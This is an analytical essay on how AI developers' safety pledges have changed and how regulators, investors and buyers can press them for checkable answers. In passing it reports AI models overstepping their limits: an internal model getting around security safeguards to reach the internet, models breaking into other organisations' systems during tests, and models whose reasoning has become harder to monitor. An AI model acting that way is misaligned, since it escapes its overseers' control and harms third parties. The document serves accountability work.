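In its first framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The second version, from October 2024, was more flexible about tests, but Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under a later revision of that version, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only once the required safeguards were in place.

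The rewrite of 24 February 2026 ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety, and Anthropic will wait until it can do the same. Anthropic has no duty to delay if competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which seems the most likely case. In April 2026 it added a reminder that it remains free to delay in that case.

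Anthropic's reason for changing the promise is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

| Developer | First promise | What changed | Stated reason |
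|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors | One company's pause may leave the world less safe |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no further development of a model whose risk stays "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: safeguards may be relaxed if a rival releases a risky model without them | A rival's release can change the overall risk |
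| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or add other protocols | February 2025: compliance may depend on other companies | Society gains only if all the relevant companies take similar measures |
| Meta | February 2025: stop development at critical risk | By June 2026: weaker or void, according to outside reviewers | None given in the reviewers' main findings |

Google DeepMind's first promise was always weaker than the others, because the company could satisfy it by adding "other protocols" instead of stopping. OpenAI also changed more than its commitments on pausing. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered persuasion, with a top threshold for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because persuasion didn't fit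 its definition of severe harm. A model can't cross a threshold that the company has deleted, and someone who reads only the current version won't know to ask about it.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Those views matter more for the reviewers' grades than for this finding, because anyone can compare two versions of a framework to see whether a sentence was removed. For Meta, the institute's main findings don't identify the removed sentence, so a reader has to compare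 the versions or ask Meta to.

The companies can't revise one version of the promise, because governments published it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, all four agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. A legislator could quote that text and ask each company, "Do you still consider yourself bound by this sentence? If not, on what date did you stop, and whom did you tell?"

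### Pauses without a promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed training anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. He stressed that no incident had forced the decision.

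These delays count against the idea that a company with a weak pledge will never stop. They also show that "pause" is unclear unless the company specifies what it is pausing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in general releases, whereas Lotz describes a delay in training. A company that holds back a release can still train the model and use it internally, and a company that delays one training run can still release the models it already has. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". An outsider would need the original start date to judge that, since six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice if the schedule was already slipping.

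In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". No observation could show that to be false, since it depends on what Anthropic comes to believe. He also promises that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Anthropic's logs could confirm this with two dates, when training ended and when that use began. But "advances the frontier" is vague, so the question to send is "Which models have you trained since 30 November, and which of them did you decide did not advance the frontier?"

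### Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026

In November a threshold in Anthropic's framework took effect on the strength of a forecast. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which worries Anthropic because faster progress could bring all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic can reach it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

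1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
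3. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress fairly exactly. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient), doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is much harder to achieve than making researchers twice as productive.

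The definition changed several times before the threshold took effect. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026 and clarified it in April. The July 2026 version excludes a case that some readers might have counted. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools double it, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. The reasoning is respectable, but the change removed a way of reaching the threshold four months before the company announced that it had reached it.

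The announcement came in an unusual place, a prospectus for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to keep the document accurate as it went along. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article, compared the three versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
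| 2 November | It had missed one in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last of these, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), also removed an earlier statement that none of the company's current models exceeded the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A customer who followed only the safety pages would have missed the change.

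A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits, which makes its statements there much more credible than statements with no penalty for being false. Lawyers make most corporate documents vaguer, but here they had a reason to be more explicit. Dated amendments also leave a record of changes, which a quietly edited web page doesn't.

### The word that made the difference

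The filing depended mainly on the word "expect" in the policy. Anthropic said it was relying on future models and the overall trend "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If the policy had covered only what Anthropic observed, the company could have waited until the doubling appeared in its measurements, months after the research behind it was finished. Anthropic wrote in its 9 November system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which was about where the company was heading rather than about one model.

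OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording in August had a similar effect. It shifted the burden of proof, so doubt alone was enough to make the company respond. Both cases contradict the usual assumption that hedged wording always favours the developer.

The wording was also clear enough for an outsider to apply. On 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the policy's conditions with a new report by her colleagues at METR and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she hadn't seen the unredacted report. Anthropic publicly reached the same conclusion four days later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the acceleration at "less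 than a factor of 2", which could mean 1.1 or 1.99.

Much of the November decision still can't be checked. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or by when. Without a date, the forecast can't be proved wrong, because if progress hasn't doubled by next November, Anthropic can say it still expects it to. METR saw relevant forecasts but couldn't publish them, because its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was subject to Anthropic's redactions. Nobody can observe one of the two baselines, which is how fast progress would have been without AI.

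It is also unclear what the threshold now obliges Anthropic to do. Anthropic's policy lists measures such as ambitious security research, logging and analysing all critical AI development, and becoming better at finding jailbreaks than the outside hackers it pays. The list has no deadlines. Those are in a separate roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The stronger duties, to delay development or to commission a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross this same threshold. But Anthropic announced that the *company* had met the threshold, a day after writing that its newest released model had not. Only Anthropic can say whether any particular model, released or not, is now highly capable.

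> On what date did you decide that you had met the threshold, and who decided? Which future models did you have in mind? What rate of progress do you expect, by what date, and what rate would show that you were wrong? Which of the measures on your list were in place on 10 November? Do you now consider any model "highly capable"? If so, which one, and which duties have begun?

Anthropic could fairly withhold some details, such as a forecast of a future model's abilities, which would interest competitors and investors. It could still disclose the date and the decision-maker, and it could give the forecast to an outside evaluator who will publish next year whether it came true.

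### Grading the text and grading the conduct

Several groups have graded developers' promises, and their scores measure different things. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer graded each area using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. No company got higher than a C- for its plans to prevent a loss of control over very powerful AI. Because the weights vary between reviewers and the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't reproduce the overall grades. The written criticisms are more useful because they can be turned into questions. For example, the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

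In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, while a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. A developer would have trouble arguing that closing the gap between 35% and 52% is unrealistic, because its competitors had already written those parts, though it might have a point about the remaining 48%. The researchers graded only the written frameworks, so a developer could score well without ever running a test.

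Studies of conduct are rarer. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring scheme for the eight voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, then looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

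The study shows that most of the companies had made a promise and given the public no way to check whether they were keeping it. The 17% figure doesn't mean that most of them leave their weights unprotected, because good security is often secret and a company that publishes nothing scores zero however well it protects its weights. Someone with access to confidential material could find out in an afternoon whether a company was keeping its promise.

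The Seoul commitments included one promise that anyone can check, because it had a deadline. The signatories, including Mistral and Z.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still telling both companies to publish a full framework. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safety controls. That may be a good objection to the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral agreed to publish a framework.

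### When is vague wording justified?

Developers argue that they can't write exact rules for a science that is changing this fast, and Anthropic has tried to write such rules. Its first framework required tests every three months. In its first-year review, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round three days late, and explained that its staff had used the time to bring out the models' abilities more fully. A three-day delay is justified if it makes the test better. The framework also required models to fall short of a threshold by a factor of six, as a safety margin. Anthropic found that nobody knew how to measure such a margin reliably.

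The problem got harder as models improved. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out that its models had reached an earlier version of the AI research threshold increasingly required judgements "more subjective than we would like". An exact rule wouldn't have helped much, because no available test could have shown whether a model had reached the threshold. A badly chosen numerical threshold can also be worse than none if staff train a model to stay just below it.

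The same history also shows the drawback. After missing the three-month interval, Anthropic extended it to six months. After failing to establish the sixfold margin, it dropped the requirement. In May 2025 it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its more dangerous models, and later that month it announced that it was applying the standard for the first time. Two weeks after the admission about subjective judgements, it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some are convincing. It argued, for example, that the main danger came from the many users who might get past a filter, rather than from the few employees able to steal a model. But the changes alone don't show whether the company was learning or retreating.

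The exact rules did at least produce the admission. A framework requiring "regular" tests could not reveal a failure as small as "three days late." Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its old versions with the differences marked, because outsiders could not trace most of these changes otherwise.

Immature science is a good reason to leave the choice of test open and to let a threshold depend on judgement, but it doesn't justify leaving out who decides, when they decided, or how soon the public will hear about it. A company can write those down without knowing how models work. Competitor clauses depend on a claim about other companies, not on the state of the science, and a developer that relies on one can be asked for its evidence.

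A sensible compromise would let developers choose the test late, as long as they give the pass mark to someone outside the company before running it. They could still change their minds afterwards if they explained why, so they would keep nearly all the flexibility that Anthropic wants.

OpenAI may be moving in a similar direction. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting its framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls these early guidelines and expects them to evolve. Until the new framework is out, an asker can request the document for a particular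 run. That document should exist if OpenAI follows its own advice.

### Questions for any framework

The questions below are about what the developer did under its safety framework, not how good the framework is. For each one, there should be some record that an auditor could inspect.

| Question | Record that could contradict the answer |
|---|---|
| Which thresholds did you assess in the past year, on which models, including those you never released? | Dated assessments; list of training runs |
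| Who carried out each assessment, and who approved it? | Signed approvals |
| What result would have meant that the model had crossed the threshold, and when did you write that down? | A document dated before the test |
| Who could have overruled the decision? Did anyone disagree, and did anyone overrule them? | Minutes; former staff |
| On the day you reached a threshold, which promised safeguards were working? When did you add the rest? | Deployment logs |
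| Which deadlines slipped, and by how long? | Earlier versions of the plan |
| What changed in the text since the last version, and why? Which past decision would have come out differently under the old wording? | Both versions; the earlier decision |
| Have you relied on a clause about competitors? What did you know about them at the time? | The memo behind the decision |

Some of these already have public answers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for instance, shows that the company planned in February 2026 to beat its paid outside hackers at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027, and that it counts the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, so an auditor would want to see the comparison. But the target was public before the result, so the public could also have seen if the company had missed it.

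Answering the question about overruling often requires looking outside the framework. Formally, an independent trust will choose the majority of Anthropic's board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the safety group. An answer that names a committee is therefore incomplete unless it also names whoever can dismiss or ignore that committee.

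Developers will find the question about old wording the most awkward, and it is hard to answer with a general statement. If no past decision would have come out differently, the change was probably a clarification, which is how Anthropic described its April 2026 edits. If any would have, the developer has to explain why the old rule was wrong about that model.

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and its board gets a quarterly update on those reports, whether or not they turned out to be true. A regulator could ask how many reports the last four updates contained, how many Anthropic substantiated, and what it changed as a result. Anthropic should be able to give the first number straight away. If a company of that size had received no reports, the regulator should also ask whether staff know the channel exists.

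A hospital can skip most of this and ask its vendor whether the underlying model has reached any threshold in its developer's framework and, if so, which safeguards the developer now requires.

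## Asking with the force of law

Congressman Casar asked OpenAI how often its internal models had overstepped their limits in the past year and got no number. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, and it can fine a company for leaving out the answer.

How well a penalty deters lying depends on its size and the chance of detection. Suppose a false answer would win a developer €2 million of business and has a 5% chance of being discovered. A developer that cared only about money would lie unless the penalty were above €40 million. Most developers care about other things too, and would lose customers if caught, so a smaller penalty would usually be enough. But a modest fine does little if nobody checks the answers, and doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine.

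The effect of a penalty also depends on what it punishes. If a law punishes only false answers, a developer can stay silent, and if it punishes silence as well, the developer can still reply with true generalities. An authority can stop that only by punishing incomplete answers, and it can't show that an answer is incomplete unless the question specified what a complete one would contain. A regulator therefore needs precise wording at least as much as a buyer does.

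### The European route from a conversation to a fine

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models. All of them owe some documentation, and under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It has five steps available:

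1. **Dialogue.** The office discusses a developer's practices with its staff. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these talks are "a first tool of choice", which the office planned to intensify after August.
2. **A formal request under Article 91.** The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for it.
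3. **An evaluation under Article 92.** If the information is insufficient, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the source code.
4. **Measures under Article 93.** The office can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also turn a developer's offer to fix a problem into a binding commitment.
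5. **A fine under Article 101.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can incur the fine in step 5 for a bad answer as well as for a bad safeguard. One with a turnover of €20 billion could in theory owe €600 million for a misleading reply about a model that turned out to be safe. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for information failures, 1% or €7.5 million, but that limit comes from Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities.

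Article 101 applies to negligent answers as well as deliberate ones. A developer that sends a count without checking its records properly is therefore at risk even if it believed the count.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. They were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a "simple request", but not for ignoring it. If it doesn't reply, the Commission can issue a decision that compels an answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence for AI, in which a developer that ignores the first request gets a second one and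 risks a fine for silence only after that.

The more than 30 companies often mentioned in news reports received questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The Commission asked fewer developers about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that it had not sent some developers a safety request because it had already been in close contact with them. She didn't name the recipients in August, but Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that by October she had named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies.

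Virkkunen has described what the safety questions were about:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- whether models run in environments they can't break out of;
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what happens to their recommendations;
- how developers monitor the use of a model after its release.

These are sensible topics, but how much the Commission learns will depend on how it words its questions. If it published the questions once the replies were in, outsiders could judge the questions and buyers could reuse the good ones.

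The next round was about the summer's incidents, in which models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

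These questions are better than the August topics suggest. A count can be shown to be wrong, and a European organisation whose systems were attacked can contradict an answer that leaves it out. A company could answer the question about changes with intentions, so the Commission would do well to ask for the date of each change.

No answers are public yet. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

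The companies may also argue that the law doesn't reach these incidents at all. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think they could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers disagree. The Commission could avoid part of this argument by tying its questions to products on sale:

> Which of the models involved in these incidents, or later versions of them, have you released in the EU? For each, attach the risk assessment from before the incident and the current one, and mark what the incident changed.

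The AI Office can check what developers tell it with help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Mätzler adds that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. A hospital's vendor that repeatedly has to write "our supplier has not told us" could use the second channel.

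The office has few people for this work. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged the EU to improve its ability to verify what developers report about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on the developers' own declarations.

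### A public list of judgement calls

Regulators can also miss a question because the developer presents a choice as a technical detail. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) takes an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so it sometimes declines to answer during a test of its dangerous abilities. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task.

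Counting refusals as successes is a cautious choice, and it can change a result a lot. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 35. Its score is 75% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 62% if the tester drops them. A regulator comparing two developers' scores needs to know which rule each developer used.

Martino Lena's other examples are management decisions that better science wouldn't have settled. OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, relying mainly on the model's own good behaviour. Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company.

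Under the proposal, the AI Office would keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's development where such choices arise, from identifying risks to monitoring the finished product. Each developer would record what it chose at each point and on what principle. The office could then see which developers were consistent outliers and ask them why, but it wouldn't tell them what to choose.

This would solve a real problem for people who write questions, since an asker can't query a choice without knowing that someone made it. On its own, though, it would collect a lot of reassurance. Nearly every developer can explain its choices in terms of caution and proportionality. The taxonomy would be more useful if each entry also had to include what the developer rejected and what difference it made:

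> How did you count refusals in this test? What would the score have been under each of the other methods you considered? Who chose the method, and had they already seen the results?

### California requires documents on a schedule

No US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

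| Document | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly; changes published with a justification within 30 days | Public |
| Transparency report | All covered developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State emergency services office, in confidence |
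| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Authorities, in confidence |

The basic transparency report can contain almost no safety information. It must give the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. A system card counts as a transparency report, so a developer that already published one may have had little to change.

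SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. This lets the state enforce voluntary promises, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Whoever was right, OpenAI would have had a harder time defending the release if the wording had been clearer.

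The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model and theft of model weights count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent breaking into Hugging Face during a test might not qualify, and the developer makes that judgement first. A regulator could ask, "Which incidents did you consider reporting and decide not to report, and which part of the definition did each one fail to meet?"

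Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If a statement about catastrophic risk had contained a mistake like Anthropic's incomplete count of risky test runs, good faith alone would not have protected the company, because the state could still have argued that a reasonable company would have checked its search. The exception is therefore closer to Europe's rule on negligence than it looks.

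The penalty is much smaller than Europe's. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. If a violation has a 5% chance of being detected, the expected fine is at most $50,000. But a developer could commit several violations, and a public lawsuit over a false safety claim would probably hurt it more than the fine.

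Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They kept a useful rule on redactions. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can then compare the two versions years after publication.

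*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as trusting developers to design their own safeguards while giving the government the means to verify their claims. A year after the governor signed the law, the report still lists basic questions for California to settle, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs more capacity for evaluation. So far, the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

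New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### Safety claims as advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask AI developers about safety without an AI law, because it can act against any company that deceives consumers. Merken and Scarcella explain that this power could cover a developer that hides known weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

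Under the FTC's rules, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim at the time it makes it. An investigator can therefore ask a question that is unusually hard to answer with reassurance:

> On the day you published this sentence, what evidence did you have for it? Attach that evidence, with its dates.

In 2025 the FTC used this approach against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general text. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general found that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. A hospital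 shown a figure like this can ask how many summaries the vendor checked. Even if the vendor found no severe hallucinations, it would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000.

Both cases began with a number, because the law rarely applies to vague praise. OpenAI's claim of "universal monitoring" is specific enough to test, although the FTC would also have to show that it mattered to consumers. Anthropic's description of its safeguards as "strong" would be much harder to challenge. The power to punish false figures in advertising doesn't extend to making a company publish true ones. The subpoenas are valuable because they let the FTC ask about what developers chose not to advertise.

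### What investors can demand

The prospectus in which Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold is subject to stricter rules. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

A US statute normally gives companies some protection for forecasts that carry meaningful warnings, but that protection doesn't apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's statement rested on what it expected from future models, so its lawyers had an extra reason to keep the statement accurate.

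Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they can show they investigated properly, so they have a strong reason to ask good questions. A bank's lawyers can request the memo behind a sentence about safety and refuse to go ahead without it. The public won't see the memo, but the developer is less likely to write a sentence it can't support.

Securities law only requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. Merken and Scarcella note that a listed company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. An escaped agent that did a few thousand dollars of damage could alarm a safety researcher but be trivial to a shareholder. A company that never sells shares to the public avoids most of these duties.

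### Australia's compulsory questions

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, can send a company a notice with detailed questions and publish a summary of the answers. Most of the experience so far comes from social media, but it is the best available evidence of what regulators learn from compulsory questions.

In February 2023 the commissioner sent notices about child sexual abuse to Twitter, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord. Twitter, which was about to merge into X Corp, left some answers blank. Among other things, it didn't say how quickly it responded to reports of abuse or how it detected abuse in live video. The commissioner fined X Corp A$610,500 that October.

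Google received a formal warning for a different failure: it gave generic answers to specific questions, and combined figures for several services when asked about particular ones. A buyer who receives such answers can only complain, but the commissioner could treat them as a breach of the law because the notice had specified the services.

X Corp fought the case, arguing that the notice was addressed to Twitter Inc., which had ceased to exist in the merger before the answers were due. A federal court rejected this argument in October 2024, as did an appeal court in July 2025. A company willing to litigate can therefore delay for more than two years, by which time the information may be useless, especially if it concerns an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

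Still, the notices led X Corp to disclose numbers it would have been very unlikely to volunteer. In response to the first, it disclosed that the share of child abuse material it detected without waiting for a report fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after Elon Musk bought the company. A second notice, about online hate, included a question about staff numbers before and after the purchase. X Corp's answers showed that it had cut its safety engineers by 80% and the content moderators it employed directly by 52%. Its typical response to a report of hate had become 20% slower for public posts and 75% slower for private messages.

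Asking for the same figure on two dates made the difference. If the commissioner had asked only how many safety engineers X Corp employed, the company could have given a respectable-looking number. The question works just as well for AI:

> How many people worked full-time on testing your models for dangerous capabilities on 1 December 2025, and how many did on 1 December 2026? How many models did you release in the twelve months before each date?

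In October 2025 the commissioner sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, four AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners). The companies had to explain how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from encouragement to harm themselves. A company that doesn't comply risks a court-ordered penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. A daily penalty suits a missing answer because the total grows with each day of delay.

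### How the five routes compare

| Route | How specific the request is | Penalty | What the public sees | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request under Article 91 | The Commission chooses each question | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The topics, so far | AI Office, with outside experts |
| California's SB 53 | Fixed headings; the developer chooses the detail | Up to $1 million per violation | Frameworks and release reports, but no incident reports | Attorney general and emergency services office |
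| FTC demand | As specific as the subpoena | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Little until a case or settlement | FTC staff, using documents and testimony |
| US share prospectus | Whatever is material to investors | Investors' losses, through lawsuits | The whole document | Banks, securities regulators and investors' lawyers |
| Australian eSafety notice | Numbered questions about named services | Up to A$825,000 a day | A summary of the answers and gaps | The regulator, mostly by reading the answers |

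Australia has the best record of making specific answers public, but it has limited means of checking whether they are true. X Corp was caught because it left some answers blank, which a company lying carefully would not have done. The Commission is much better placed to detect false answers because it can test the model itself, but only the Commission benefits until it publishes something. The Commission could follow Australia's practice by publishing a summary of each reply that notes what was missing.

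California's main advantage is that a developer must report an incident even if no official suspects anything, whereas the Commission and the commissioner in Australia have to know what to ask.

### Do penalties just produce more careful lawyers?

Critics of liability argue that it puts lawyers in charge of the answers, and that they will replace anything informative with boilerplate (standard text that would suit almost any company). American case law partly supports them. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague corporate optimism, which they call "puffery", because no reasonable investor would rely on it. A statement such as "We are committed to safety" therefore carries little legal risk.

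Research on annual reports supports the worry. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found that the typical US annual report doubled in length between 1996 and 2013 and came to include more boilerplate and repeated text. New disclosure requirements explained much of the growth. Richard Cazier and colleagues found that courts and regulators were less likely to fault risk sections that were longer and had more boilerplate. If authorities judge disclosures this way, lawyers have good reason to recommend boilerplate.

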